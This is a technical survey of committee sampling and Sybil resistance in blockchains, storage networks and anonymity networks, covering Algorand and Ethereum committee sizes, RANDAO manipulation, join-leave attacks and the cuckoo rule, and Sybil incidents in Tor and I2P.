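Algorand now runs a different protocol. In *Analyzing the Real-World Security of the Algorand Blockchain*, Benhamouda, Blum and colleagues describe seven types of committee, with average sizes from 20 for block proposers to 6,000 for one of the committees that restart a failed attempt. The sizes and quorums they list match those in Algorand's specification, *Elementary Data Types*.

| Committee | Average seats | Quorum | Byzantine share assumed |
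|---|---|---|---|
| Algorand, research design, ordinary step | 2,000 | over 1,370 | 20% |
| Algorand, research design, final step | 10,000 | over 7,400 | 20% |
| Algorand today, choosing one proposal ("soft") | 2,990 | 2,267 | 20% |
| Algorand today, confirming it ("cert") | 1,500 | 1,112 | 20% |
| Algorand today, moving to a new attempt ("next") | 5,000 | 3,838 | 20% |
| Ethereum, beacon committee | at least 128 | two thirds | one third |

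Algorand's current quorums favour safety over liveness. If Byzantine members hold 20% of the weight and stay silent, the honest members of a soft, cert or next committee miss the quorum in about one draw in 200. The chance that an attacker can complete two conflicting quorums in a cert committee is far below one in a trillion. A missed quorum only causes a delay, because later committees can start a new attempt. But if much more than a quarter of the weight is offline, most draws miss the quorum and the ledger halts.

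Benhamouda and colleagues proved that the overall design is sound, but some of their numerical guarantees are weak. They could not establish a meaningful minimum probability for the events that their proof of liveness under partial synchrony relies on. It is also unclear how the developers calculated the committee sizes. When a user asked about this in the thread *Consensus parameters* on Algorand's forum, someone confirmed the numbers but could not explain the calculation. The same person pointed out that the specification at the time gave the cert committee 1,550 seats and a quorum of 2,227, which the committee could practically never have reached. Evaluations of such systems should therefore check the running code as well as the documents.

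Ethereum's committees of 128 members are much safer than their size suggests. According to eth2book.info's *Part 2*, a technical guide to the protocol, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin calculated that committees need at least 111 members to limit an attacker with a third of the validators to a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance (about one in a trillion) of getting a two-thirds majority in a committee. The designers rounded this up to 128, the next power of two. The guide's own calculation gives a minimum of 109 members, and a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a committee of 128.

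This calculation covers an attacker who takes over a committee completely. The same attacker would have enough seats to block a two-thirds vote in about half of all 128-member committees. Algorand needs bigger committees because each one has to reach a decision by itself, and because the gap between 20% and one third is much smaller than the gap between one third and two thirds.

Ethereum can tolerate blocked committees because they no longer decide anything alone. Every 6.4 minutes, it divides the work of voting by shuffling all validators into new committees, so that each validator votes once in that period. A block still needs two thirds of the total stake to become final. With 881,000 validators, each committee has about 430 members, and the 64 committees that vote at the same moment act as one group of about 27,500.

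A designer can also keep a committee small by raising its quorum. One contributor to the Ethereum research thread *Strict voting threshold (e.g. 99%) instead of 2/3?* suggested accepting a block with either 42 votes out of 50 or 90 out of 135. An attacker with a third of the stake has less than a one in a trillion chance of getting enough seats to meet either quorum. Nine silent members can block the committee of 50, but blocking the larger one takes 46, which is why the contributor meant the two as alternatives.

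### Attackers who wait for the draw

All these probabilities assume that the attacker's members are Byzantine before the draw. An adaptive adversary waits for the result, then bribes, hacks or disconnects the selected members. In a network of a million members with a committee of 500, it needs to corrupt only 167 members, or 0.017% of the network.

Ethereum's sync committee has 512 members, who serve for about 27 hours and sign the latest blocks for users that can't follow the whole chain. The developers at Snowfork counted the committee as captured once dishonest validators hold 342 seats. An attacker with half of all validators has less than a one in 80 trillion chance of getting that many in a random draw. However, the members are public, and they sign 8,192 times before a new committee takes over. An attacker who can choose which validators to corrupt needs to corrupt 342 of the 881,000,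 and fewer operators if some run several of the chosen validators.

With sortition, only the selected member knows that she has won a seat until she votes. An attacker who can disconnect 10,000 of a million equal members has to pick them blindly, and hits about 20 members of a 2,000-seat committee. But a member can still sell her vote. A briber can check the same proof of selection that she shows the other members, so an attacker can advertise a payment to anyone who presents a valid proof. The Byzantine share therefore has to include everyone who would accept a bribe from the start.

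Once a committee member votes, the attacker knows who she is. Agreement takes several steps, so if she had to vote again, the attacker could corrupt her in between. Chen and Micali therefore designed a protocol in which a completely new committee can carry out each step, a property they call player replaceability. Members vote once and keep no secrets apart from their private keys, so anyone who has followed the public messages can take the next step.

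The attacker might still corrupt Ann right after she votes for 1 and have her sign a vote for 0 in the same step, with the same winning ticket. An attacker who did this to the whole committee could produce quorums for both values.

Chen and Micali close the gap by having members erase their keys. Each key can sign for one step only. Ann signs her vote, erases the key and then sends the vote, so an attacker who takes over her computer afterwards can't sign another vote for that step. This works only if she erases the key before the attacker takes over. In the Algorand software, members update their keys only once per iteration of the protocol, not after every message. Benhamouda and colleagues suspect that the developers chose this for efficiency, since real attackers need some time to break into a computer. Their own proofs assume an update after every message.

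Erasing keys also protects finished blocks from attackers who corrupt committee members long afterwards, a threat that Algorand Foundation's *Pixel* describes. As with long-range attacks, nobody can check that members have erased their keys, but Byzantine members who keep them gain little, because the quorum is already large enough to tolerate their voting for conflicting blocks.

*Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) instead proposes drawing a separate committee for each possible vote. Ann includes the value she wants to vote for in the input to the VRF, so whether her ticket for 1 wins is independent of whether her ticket for 0 wins. After she has voted for 1, she is no more useful than anyone else to an attacker who needs votes for 0, so she doesn't have to erase anything.

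Suppose there are 10,000 members, 2,000 of them Byzantine, and each ticket wins with probability 10%. A quorum is 667 votes, two thirds of the 1,000 seats that one draw fills on average. Honest members try one ticket each and Byzantine members try two, so there are 12,000 tickets and about 1,200 winners. Two conflicting quorums would need 1,334 winners. A designer can make conflicting quorums as unlikely as they want by making committees larger.

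This method suits votes with few possible values. If members voted directly on blocks, a Byzantine member could keep changing a block until one version produced a winning ticket. Abraham and colleagues' protocols avoid this problem because they decide only between 0 and 1.

### When committees can't save messages

All of these protocols also assume that an attacker may corrupt Ann the moment she sends a vote but can't stop that vote from reaching the others. Chen and Micali compare the attacker to a government that can't take back a message WikiLeaks has already spread. The comparison fails if the attacker controls the router that Ann's messages leave through. Gilad and colleagues also note that a block doesn't fit into one network packet, so a very fast attacker could disconnect its proposer during the few seconds it takes to send.

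Abraham and colleagues proved that this assumption is necessary. If the attacker can corrupt up to f members and delete messages those members have just sent, any protocol that succeeds with probability ¾ + ε must send at least (εf)² messages on average. This minimum quadruples when f doubles, whereas with sortition the number of messages grows roughly in proportion to the membership. The result holds even if the protocol uses proof of work and corrupt members only drop messages.

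The proof extends one by Dolev and Reischuk for protocols without random choices. Suppose a sender has to pass a 0 or a 1 to everyone, and the attacker can corrupt 20 members. Now compare two situations:

1. The sender sends 0. The attacker corrupts a group of ten other members, who don't write to each other and ignore the first ten messages that each receives. Everybody else must settle on 0. If the group receives at most 100 messages in total, at least one of its members, Carl, receives ten or fewer.
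2. Carl is honest. The attacker corrupts the other nine members of his group and the ten or fewer people who write to him, and blocks their messages to him.

Carl behaves the same way in both situations, because ignoring every message looks the same as receiving none. The remaining honest members therefore settle on 0 again. But Carl has heard nothing, so he has to guess. If he would guess 1, the group disagrees, and if he would guess 0, the attacker does the same thing when the sender sends 1. The only way to prevent this is to send the group more than 100 messages.

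Without random choices, the attacker can work out in advance who will write to Carl. When members choose at random whom to write to, the attacker has to wait until somebody writes to Carl, then corrupt the sender and delete the message. That is why the general result needs an attacker who can delete messages.

If an attacker can't delete messages already sent, committees can come close to the classical fault bounds. Abraham and colleagues' protocols withstand an adaptive adversary that controls just under half the members in a synchronous network, or just under a third in a partially synchronous one, but members must already know each other's public keys. Without any such preparation, a protocol in which honest members broadcast only C messages in total can't reliably survive C adaptive corruptions. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) proves that if messages can take arbitrarily long and the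 protocol must finish with probability 1, the number of messages again grows with the square of the number of Byzantine members the protocol can withstand. This holds even if the attacker must choose all its victims at the start.

### Trying many seeds

An attacker who can influence the seed can repeat the draw until they win. If the seed is the hash of the latest block, which is the obvious choice, whoever proposes that block can change the seed. Chen and Micali warn that an attacker with a thousandth of the money could then keep control of every future block. Each small change to a payment in the block gives a new hash and a new draw, which the attacker wins with probability 1/1,000. Finding a block that makes the attacker the next proposer too therefore takes about 1,000 attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in less than a second.

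In Gilad and colleagues' design, the proposer computes the next seed by applying the VRF to the current seed and the round number. The payments don't affect the seed, so the proposer can't vary them to generate millions of candidate seeds. If the proposer leaves out the seed or proposes an invalid block, everybody hashes the current seed instead. A Byzantine proposer can therefore choose between only two seeds.

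Since anyone can create any number of keys, an attacker could also leave the seed alone, wait until it is public, and generate keys until one has a winning ticket, then move coins to it. Gilad and colleagues prevent this by counting only keys and balances from some time before the seed, such as a day. The period has to be long enough for at least one honest member to have contributed to the seed, even if the attacker controls the network for part of that time. But the longer it is, the more committee members will have sold their coins in the meantime and no longer have a stake in the network. Gilad and colleagues suggest using the smaller of a member's old and current balances, but did not explore the idea.

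### Withholding the last contribution

Ethereum builds its seed, called RANDAO, from contributions by block proposers. Each proposer signs the number of the current epoch, a period of 32 slots that can each hold one block, and the protocol mixes the hash of that signature into the seed. The seed at the end of the epoch determines who will propose later blocks. A proposer can't choose their contribution, but can withhold it by not publishing a block.

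An attacker with the last two slots of an epoch can publish both blocks, either one, or neither, and so choose among four seeds. With the last k slots, the attacker can choose among 2^k seeds, as Alpturer and Weinberg explain in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024). Suppose publishing both blocks would give the attacker 7 slots in the next epoch, and withholding the last block would give 11. By withholding it, the attacker gives up the reward for one block and gains four slots.

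*RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) lists the share of blocks an attacker can propose with the best possible strategy. An attacker with 5% of the stake can propose 5.05% of all blocks, one with 25% can propose 26.02%, and one with 35% can propose just under 37%. The strategy also takes later epochs into account. *Pseudo-MDPs* (2025) points out that an attacker with the final slots of one epoch can improve their chances of getting the final slots of the next, which makes those slots more valuable than others.

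These gains are small, but they are calculated as if every block were worth the same. Alpturer and colleagues also modelled an attacker who earns a large bonus for five or more blocks in a row, for example by manipulating the prices that a lending service relies on. With 25% of the stake, this attacker's best strategy raises income by about 7%, compared with 4% when all blocks are worth the same. Alpturer and colleagues chose the size of the bonus for illustration, and there is little evidence so far that anyone on Ethereum systematically exploits consecutive blocks.

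An attacker who can choose among 2^k seeds multiplies the probability of a bad committee draw by at most 2^k. An attacker with a third of Ethereum's stake gets the last ten slots of an epoch about once in 59,000 epochs, or every 262 days, and can then choose among 1,024 seeds. The chance of taking over a particular 128-member committee then rises from 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to at most 5.7 × 10⁻¹². A designer can make up for this with larger committees. The earlier example of 1,100 seats needs about 400 more to offset a factor of 1,024.

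Larger committees don't help when the prize is the right to propose blocks, so researchers have also tried to make withholding impossible or unprofitable:

- Members can divide each contribution into shares and distribute them in advance, so that the others can reconstruct it if its owner withholds it. Do, Tran and Le (2024), in *RANDAO-based RNG*, found that this prevents the attack under favourable network conditions.
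- Members can commit to their contributions first and reveal them in a random order. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) uses this method, which keeps an attacker from arranging to go last, although somebody still has to.
- The protocol can run the mixed contributions through a delay function, so that the last contributor has to decide before anyone can know the result. This again relies on the attacker having no faster hardware, which Nieto and colleagues call a strong and debatable assumption.
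- Longer epochs reduced the attacker's gain in all four of the reward models that Alpturer and colleagues tested.

Alpturer and colleagues also tested fines for missing any of the last eight slots of an epoch. The fine is highest for the last slot and increases with the number of misses. If κ is the basic penalty, missing only the last slot costs 1.125κ, and missing the last two costs 2.34κ. With a large enough κ, an attacker can gain almost nothing by withholding blocks. But an honest validator whose connection fails in the last slot pays the same fine.

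## Keeping an honest majority in every group as members change

A storage network can't draw a new committee for every decision, as a ledger can, because its members have to keep the files between decisions. Storage networks usually divide their members into many small, long-lasting groups. Suppose 10,000 members form 100 groups of 100, and each group stores a hundredth of the files. If everyone in one group writes to everyone else in that group, they send about 10,000 messages, compared with about 100 million if all 10,000 members wrote to one another.

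A request for a file travels from group to group. Every member of one group sends it to every member of the next, who accept it only if more than half of the sending group sent the same thing. An attacker with a majority in one group can delete the files that group stores and block or alter the requests that pass through it. So every group needs an honest majority, or more than two thirds honest members if it uses a protocol that tolerates only less than a third of members being faulty.

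The simplest method is to put each newcomer in a random group. If an attacker has 100 of the 10,000 identities and there are 100 groups, each group gets one of the attacker's identities on average. By the same arithmetic as for random committees, the attacker practically never gets a majority in any group.

### Rejoining until the draw is right

This changes if members can leave and come back. In a join-leave attack, the attacker picks a target group and makes each identity leave and rejoin until it lands there. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/100, so an identity needs about 100 attempts on average. After roughly 9,900 rejoins, all 100 identities are in the target group, where they outvote its 99 honest members. At one rejoin per second, this takes less than three hours, and the attacker never has more than 1% of the network. If the group uses a one-third bound, 50 identities are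 enough. Haeupler and Paramonov (2026) note in *Maintaining Random Assignments under Adversarial Dynamics* that with g groups, the attacker needs only a 1/g share of the network.

Sen and Freedman (2012) report in *Commensal Cuckoo* that attacks of this kind have succeeded against real storage networks. The network can't turn away returning members because they rejoin with new keys and look like any other newcomer. If every member had one lasting credential, the network could send returning members back to their old groups. Randomly reassigning every member after each join would stop the attack, but it would mean moving 10,000 members for every newcomer.

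### Moving a few others on every join

Scheideler (2005), in *How to Spread Adversarial Nodes?*, asked how little shuffling is enough. His rotation rule arranges members in a ring, where neighbours form groups, and moves a fixed number of them on each join:

1. The newcomer takes the place of a random member.
2. The displaced member takes the place of another random member, and so on, until k − 1 members have lost their places.
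3. The last displaced member gets a new place at a random point in the ring.

Each join thus sends k members to random places. The attacker controls the newcomer, but the other k − 1 are a random sample of the network, in which attackers have some share β. In the long run, the members of a target group therefore come from a mixture of these arrivals, and the attacker's share of the group settles at about

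[1 + (k − 1)β] / k.

With k = 1, only newcomers arrive, and the attacker gets the whole group. With k = 2, the attacker's share of the group is (1 + β)/2, where β is its share of the network, so it always has more than half. With k = 3, its share is (1 + 2β)/3, which is less than half if β is below one quarter. Scheideler proved that these thresholds hold for large enough groups. With k = 2, an attacker can gain a majority with only as many identities as a group has members, however large the network is. An attacker with 1% of the network can reach 34% of a group if k = 3 and 26% if k = 4, so groups with a one-third bound need k to be at least 4.

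The better-known cuckoo rule comes from Awerbuch and Scheideler (2009), in *Towards a Scalable and Robust DHT*. A DHT, or distributed hash table, is a storage network of this kind. The rule works as follows:

1. Every member has a position between 0 and 1, and members with neighbouring positions form a group.
2. A newcomer gets a random position.
3. Everyone in a small interval around that position, which contains k members on average, moves to a new random position. These moves don't trigger any others.

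An attacker who gets an identity into the target group pushes out some of the attackers already there. Haeupler and Paramonov analyse a simplified version, in which k random members of the newcomer's group move. Suppose k = 5, attackers make up β = 10% of the network, and they hold 40% of the target group. A successful rejoin adds one attacker and evicts five members, two of them attackers on average, for a net loss of one attacker. Attackers evicted from other groups also land in the target by chance, adding half an attacker per successful rejoin on average, which reduces the net loss to half an attacker. Gains and losses balance when the attackers' share of the group is β + 1/k, which is 30% here.

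### What the proof covers

This rule very probably keeps an honest majority in every group for a long time if k is at least 3 and the attackers' share is at most 0.5 − 1.1/k (Haeupler and Paramonov, Lemma 7). The proof uses the fact that the number of attackers in a group tends to fall once they hold noticeably more than the balance point of β + 1/k. Each event changes their number by at most k, so they would need a long run of favorable events to reach a majority, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially with group size.

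The lemma also gives a figure of 0.166, but for k = 3 its formula gives 0.5 − 0.367 = 0.133. The printed figure equals 0.5 − 1/k, which leaves out the safety margin. It also matches a separate assumption in the proof, that attackers make up at most a sixth of the network, which keeps the groups from becoming too unequal in size. A designer who relies on this proof should use the lower of the two limits, which is 13.3% for k = 3 and one sixth for any larger k. The earlier proofs by Awerbuch and Scheideler allow any attacker share below one half if k is large enough.

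The proof also doesn't help in choosing a group size. For groups of 100 and k = 3, its final inequality (printed without its minus sign) shows only that the probability of failure is below 99.9%. To bring that bound down to one in a billion, groups would need more than a million members.

Under the cuckoo rule, an attacker in a network of n members can still bring n/(2kg) chosen identities together in a chosen group (Lemma 8). In the example network with k = 3, that is 16 identities. If placement were really random, the chance that 16 given identities all landed in one given group would be 1 in 10³². The 16 are still a minority, so they can't change a file or block a request. But if members can read the files they store, the attacker can copy a chosen file by getting just one identity into the group that stores it.

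### What happens in simulation

Sen and Freedman simulated the cuckoo rule with groups of 64 on average. They also found a better strategy for the attacker than aiming at one group. The attacker always rejoins with an identity from the group where its share is smallest, which leaves its identities in the other groups in place. The table shows the largest share of attackers in the network at which no group failed during 100,000 rejoins in any of three runs.

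| Members | Cuckoo rule, groups fail at one third | Changed rule, groups fail at one third | Cuckoo rule, groups fail at one half | Changed rule, groups fail at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 18.5% |
| 2,048 | 0.8% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| 8,192 | 0.2% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 16.6% |

In theory, the cuckoo rule with k = 4 tolerates up to 20% attackers when groups are very large and fail once a third of their members are attackers. The simulated network of 8,192 members tolerated only 16 attackers, or about 0.2%. Even if all 16 had gathered in one group, they would have made up less than a third of its normal 64 members, so they could only have taken over a group that had shrunk. Group sizes did become very unequal. In one run, joins that should each have moved four members moved anywhere from none to 18. Sometimes several newcomers also joined the same group before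 it had time to recover.

Sen and Freedman's changed rule, commensal cuckoo, removes much of this bad luck:

- A group turns a newcomer away until it has received at least k − 1 evicted members from elsewhere since its last newcomer. The newcomer then draws another position.
- Each join evicts k random members of the group if it has the average size, and proportionally more or fewer otherwise.

This rule raises the tolerated share from 0.2% to 6.5% in the largest network, and that share hardly falls as the network grows. The evidence is still limited, since Sen and Freedman published no proof, and an attacker who rejoins once a second can make 100,000 attempts in 28 hours. The rule also allows a new attack. Evicted attackers can leave the network instead of moving to their new group, which then keeps waiting for arrivals and turning newcomers away. To prevent this, the group that sends a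 member can announce the move, so that the receiving group can count it even if the member never arrives.

### Attackers who stay and honest members who are pushed out

Attackers can also take over a group by never leaving. *Analytical Study of Adversarial Strategies in Cluster-based Overlays* (Anceaume, Ludinard and colleagues, 2009) models groups whose honest members come and go while attackers keep their places. Suppose a group of 100 contains 10 attackers, and one newcomer in ten is an attacker. Each time an honest member leaves, there is a 10% chance that an attacker takes the empty place, so after about 400 departures, half the members are attackers. The same happens in other groups, so the attackers' share of the whole network grows too.

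Anceaume and colleagues propose giving every identity a limited lifetime. A certification authority signs each member's certificate with a start date, and the member's identity changes at fixed intervals after that date. Everyone can calculate when an identity has expired and cut off members who keep using it. In their model, the share of captured groups then stays below a limit that doesn't depend on how many were captured at the start. The drawback is that members have to keep moving between groups, even when nobody is attacking.

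Attackers can also knock honest members offline by flooding them with traffic. Gambs, Guerraoui and colleagues (2011), in *Scalable and Secure Aggregation in Distributed Networks*, note that the cuckoo rule then needs a companion rule that moves some members whenever anyone leaves. Even with this rule, the theory holds only for attacker shares up to one fifth, down from one half.

### Networks that grow and shrink

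The cuckoo rule's guarantees assume that the network stays roughly the same size. If a network with ten groups of 100 grows to a million members and still has ten groups, each contains 100,000 members, and the advantage of small groups is gone. Guerraoui, Huc and Kermarrec (2012), in *Highly Dynamic Distributed Computing with Byzantine Failures*, designed a protocol called NOW for networks that vary between √N and N members, for example between 1,000 and a million:

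1. When somebody joins, the group they contact picks another group by a random walk along the links between groups. The chosen group takes in the newcomer, then exchanges all its members for random members of other groups.
2. When somebody leaves, their group exchanges all its members. Every group that received some of them then does the same.
3. A group that grows too large splits in two at random.
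4. If a group becomes too small, its members rejoin the network like newcomers, and the members of a randomly chosen group take over its place.

If the target size is 100, groups might split above 150 members and dissolve below 67. The upper limit must be more than twice the lower one, or the halves of a newly split group would be small enough to dissolve.

After a full exchange, a group is a fresh random sample of the network, so the calculation for random committees applies to it. A departure requires a second round of exchanges because the first group may have contained unusually many attackers, whom the first round moved into other groups. Guerraoui and colleagues prove that every group very probably keeps more than two thirds honest members if attackers make up less than one third of the network by some fixed margin. They assume a synchronous network and an attacker who can corrupt members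 only when they join.

NOW moves a lot of members each time one leaves. In the example network of 10,000, one group exchanges its members with about 63 other groups, which then exchange all of theirs. This takes around 6,400 exchanges of two members each, so reshuffling everyone would be simpler. In a network of a million with groups of 100, a departure causes about 10,000 exchanges, but these move only 2% of the members.

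### Making groups smaller

In all these schemes, group size must grow with the logarithm of the network size to keep every group safe. In Tiny Groups, Jaiyeola and colleagues use much smaller groups by accepting that a few will fail. Their group size grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the network size. For a million members, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and the logarithm of that is about 4.3, although the real group sizes are some multiple of these numbers.

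Suppose attackers make up 10% of a network with groups of nine. About one group in 1,100 has an attacker majority, so a request that passes through 20 groups has about a 1.8% chance of reaching at least one such group. With groups of three, one group in 36 has an attacker majority, and the chance rises to 43%. For this reason, Jaiyeola and colleagues argue that groups can't get much smaller than theirs. A small failure rate is acceptable for collecting statistics or sharing files that exist elsewhere, but not for a ledger.

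The puzzles that members solve for their expiring identities also protect Tiny Groups from join-leave attacks. Each new identity requires a solved puzzle and gets a random place, so an attacker with 10% of the computing power gets about 10% of the places assigned in each period. An attacker that gives up an identity because it landed in the wrong place wastes the work of solving its puzzle. Under the cuckoo rule, in contrast, an attacker with few identities can leave and rejoin as often as it likes to get a new random place.

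### Redrawing on a schedule

The cuckoo and rotation rules are designed for groups, but proactive resampling works for anything a system assigns at random, such as jobs to machines. If a member gets a place at time t, the system draws a new place for them at t + 2, t + 4, t + 8 and so on.

An identity that lands in the target group usually loses its place two steps later. To have it there at a chosen moment, the attacker needs a draw that puts it in the group and lasts until then. Because the gaps between draws grow, each identity gets only roughly 13 such chances over 10,000 steps. In the example network, that would put about 12 of the attacker's 100 identities in the target group instead of all 100. Unlike the cuckoo rule, proactive resampling also makes it hard to bring particular members together.

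In 2022, Bhattacharya, Saranurak and Sukprasert claimed a stronger guarantee against an attacker who can remove machines. The number of jobs on any machine, they claimed, would very probably stay within about a logarithmic factor of what a completely fresh draw would give. Haeupler and Paramonov refute this with what they call a temporal selection attack, in which the attacker changes the odds before each draw and doesn't need to repeat any.

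Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each send a message to a hub, which forwards it along one of its four links at random. Three links lead back to the senders, and the attacker wants to get a message onto the fourth. If all three send at once, at least one message takes the fourth link with probability 37/64, or 58%. But the attacker can let Ann go first and, if her message goes elsewhere, cut her link. Ben's message then has a one in three chance of taking the fourth link. If it fails too, the attacker cuts Ben's link, and Carl's message has a one in two chance. This raises the overall probability to 75%.

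The counterexample to the 2022 guarantee does the same on a larger scale. With 10,000 jobs, an attacker can get an average of 100 onto one machine, although a fresh draw at any moment would put at most about two there. This takes about a trillion steps, so it disproves the guarantee but doesn't threaten a system of that size. A version for random walks through a network takes far fewer steps, in proportion to the number of members. The attack doesn't work if groups never change and every draw gives each group the same chance, because the attacker can't alter the odds.

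Haeupler and Paramonov's repair is to make sure that all current places come from only a few moments, since an attacker can't choose the best odds for each member separately if many members draw at once. They give two methods:

- Greedy temporal aggregation puts members who last drew at the same moment in one batch. Whenever one batch is no more than twice as large as another, all the members of both draw again together. The remaining batches differ so much in size that 10,000 members can form at most 12.
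- Landmark resampling works like proactive resampling but shifts each draw to a nearby time that is divisible by a high power of two. A member who joins at time 37 draws again at 40, 48 and 64, and one who joins at 42 draws again at 44, 48 and 64. From time 48 on, they always draw together.

If a fresh draw puts at most L attackers in a group, then a group in a network with 12 batches has at most 12L attackers. This guarantee is enough for many uses but is weak for honest majorities. To keep attackers below half of every group, a fresh draw must keep them below one twenty-fourth of the group, or about 4%. The cuckoo rule's theorem allows a much larger share but lets attackers choose where to go.

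### Messages, delay and the attacker's total share

Without a central organiser, a group's members must agree on random numbers, pass newcomers on to other groups and tell neighbouring groups who has moved. *OverChain* (Aradhya, Gilbert and Hobor, 2022) compares how much work this takes for each join. The last column assumes a million members and base-2 logarithms and ignores constant factors, so its figures are rough.

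| Scheme | Rounds of messages | Number of messages | With a million members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo rule | log N | log³ N | 20 rounds, 8,000 messages |
| NOW | log⁴ N | log⁶ N | 160,000 rounds, 64 million messages |
| OverChain | constant | log³ N | a few rounds, 8,000 messages |

At 50 milliseconds per round, a join in NOW would take over two hours. OverChain is faster because newcomers can use a blockchain to find members who know who is in each group. Each block names one member, and the members named in recent blocks (about a thousand in a network of a million) keep lists of every group's members. A newcomer solves a puzzle that also determines their group, then asks these members who else is in that group. OverChain can also recover if attackers suddenly take over many groups, but it needs a working blockchain, and newcomers need an honest copy of it.

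All these schemes only spread attackers out. If groups are the same size, the attackers' average share of a group equals their share of the network. So if attackers make up half the network, at least one group has no honest majority, however members are assigned. Aradhya and colleagues point out that the cuckoo rule and NOW assume that something else keeps Sybils out. Gambs and colleagues rely on a trusted certification authority, while Tiny Groups and OverChain require participants to solve puzzles to get identities.

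A network divided into groups also has to limit attackers more strictly than one that decides everything together. In Sen and Freedman's largest simulation, commensal cuckoo with a one-third bound withstood about 530 attackers among about 7,660 honest members. An attacker would need 3,830 identities to make up a third of the whole network. If each identity has the same price, dividing the network into groups of 64 therefore makes an attack about seven times cheaper.

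## Detecting false identities in a running network

Every admission method lets some Sybils through, so operators also have to look for them among existing members. A single Sybil usually looks like any other member, but a hundred are easier to spot because whoever runs them tends to set them up on the same day, with the same settings, and restart them together.

Much of the evidence comes from anonymity networks, which accept volunteers' machines with few checks. Tor sends a user's traffic through a guard relay, which sees the user's address, then a middle relay, then an exit relay, which contacts the website. Someone who runs both the guard and the exit can compare the timing of the traffic and work out which user is visiting which website. A few trusted servers, the directory authorities, vote every hour on a list of running relays, and Tor archives these lists.

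### What Sybils have in common

Winter, Ensafi and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network*, built a tool called sybilhunter and ran it on nine years of Tor's archives. It looks for four things:

- **Arrivals and departures.** For each hour, sybilhunter divides the number of new relays by the total. It does the same for departures, separately, so that the two can't cancel out. A spike may be an attack.
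- **Uptime.** It notes which hours each relay was online and draws relays with similar patterns side by side. Relays with identical patterns appear as red blocks.
- **Changes of key.** A relay's fingerprint, a hash of its public key, determines which hidden services (sites reachable only through Tor) it keeps contact details for. An attacker can generate keys until one lands next to a chosen service. Sybilhunter lists the internet addresses whose relays change fingerprints most often.
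- **Settings.** Starting from one malicious relay, it ranks the others by how few characters differ between the two relays' descriptions, which include names, ports and software versions.

Investigators can also trace funds between cryptocurrency wallets. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) describes a common pattern in which one transaction sends funds to many wallets.

All these signs can have innocent causes. The relay that changed its fingerprint most often, 936 times, was apparently a home router that somebody restarted regularly. Many relays changed keys within days of each other in April 2014 because Tor had asked their operators to do so after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Some honest operators run several relays and forget to declare that they belong together.

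The table shows some of the groups that Winter and colleagues found.

| Group | Peak | Identities | How they found it | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trotsky | October 2010 | 649 | settings | botnet |
| AmazonEC2 | February 2013 | 1,424 | keys, arrivals, uptime | research |
| LizardNSA | December 2014 | 4,615 | arrivals, uptime | mischief |
| Anonpoke | December 2014 | 284 | arrivals, uptime | unknown |
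| redirect | January 2015 | 26 | test of traffic only | theft of Bitcoin logins |

Sybilhunter missed six groups, including the "redirect" relays, which joined gradually and had little in common. Winter and colleagues caught these with a second tool, exitmap, which fetches web content through every exit relay and checks whether the relay has tampered with it. This works no matter who owns the relay, but it can't detect a relay that reads traffic without changing it.

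Winter and colleagues also tested how well comparing relays' settings finds the rest of a group from one member. For relays whose operators had openly declared them as a family, 66% of searches found the whole family. For malicious groups, no search found the whole group, and most found between 30% and 60% of it. They couldn't measure how often sybilhunter wrongly flags honest relays, because nobody has a reliable list of honest relays.

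### Two groups that stayed in Tor

On 30 January 2014 an attacker added a batch of relays to Tor. The project's scanner, which raises an alarm when 50 or more new relays appear in an hourly list, reported them. Tor's staff looked at the group, decided it was too small a part of the network to matter, and left it alone until 4 July.

arma (2014), in *Tor security advisory*, counts about 115 relays with 6.4% of guard capacity. (Winter and colleagues count 121, some of which had probably joined the previous October.) When a user looked up a hidden service through one of these relays, the relay sent the service's name back along the connection, encoded in a pattern of two message types. If the user's guard also belonged to the attacker, it read the pattern and so linked the user's address to the service. Users had three guards each at the time, so the chance that at least one belonged to the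 attacker was about 1 − 0.936³, or 18%, and it grew as users switched guards. In a comment below the advisory, arma guessed that renting the machines had cost around $17,000.

A larger group, KAX17, lasted for years. The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* reports that it had been active since at least 2017 and at its peak ran over 900 of Tor's 9,000 to 10,000 relays, or about a tenth. An operator who only counted identities would have underestimated the group, because Tor sends more traffic through faster relays. At one point a user had a 16% chance of entering the network through KAX17 and a 35% chance of getting one of its middle relays.

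gk (2022), in *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*, gives the Tor Project's account of why it took so long. In December 2020 staff noticed that dozens of relays kept joining at exactly midnight on the first of the month and then slowly disappearing. They suspected a bug in Tor's software. In September 2021 they removed some relays that seemed to share an owner, and similar ones kept replacing them. An anonymous tip in October finally helped them identify the group, and both patterns stopped once they watched it closely. gk blames weak tools, a lack of staff and poor trust between the people involved. KAX17's operator had even joined Tor's mailing list to argue against removing such relays, and Nusenu, the researcher who traced the group, made the connection through a reused email address.

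### A botnet floods I2P

On 3 February 2026, I2P, another anonymity network, nearly stopped working. *Attack on I2P* (b10c, 2026) puts the start at about 7:00 UTC, when four Bitcoin nodes lost their connections through I2P. Krebs on Security (2026) traced the problem to Kimwolf, a botnet of hijacked TV boxes, picture frames and home routers. The botnet's operators wanted a backup channel for controlling it, and wrote that they had disrupted I2P by accident while trying to connect 700,000 devices.

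It is unclear how many of these got in. In a chat from that day, quoted in *Users Reporting Network Under Attack* (Chef K, 2026), a developer counted 15,000 new routers, I2P's term for its members' machines. Other users reported tens of thousands. Estimates of the network's normal size also differ. I2P's founder, Lance James, told Krebs on Security that it has 15,000 to 20,000 devices on any given day, while I2P's Wikipedia page gives about 55,000. *Time will Tell* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) cites official statistics of around 45,000.

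| Normal size | Botnet's share if 15,000 joined | Botnet's share if 700,000 joined |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000–20,000 | 43–50% | 97–98% |
| 45,000 | 25% | 94% |
| 55,000 | 21% | 93% |

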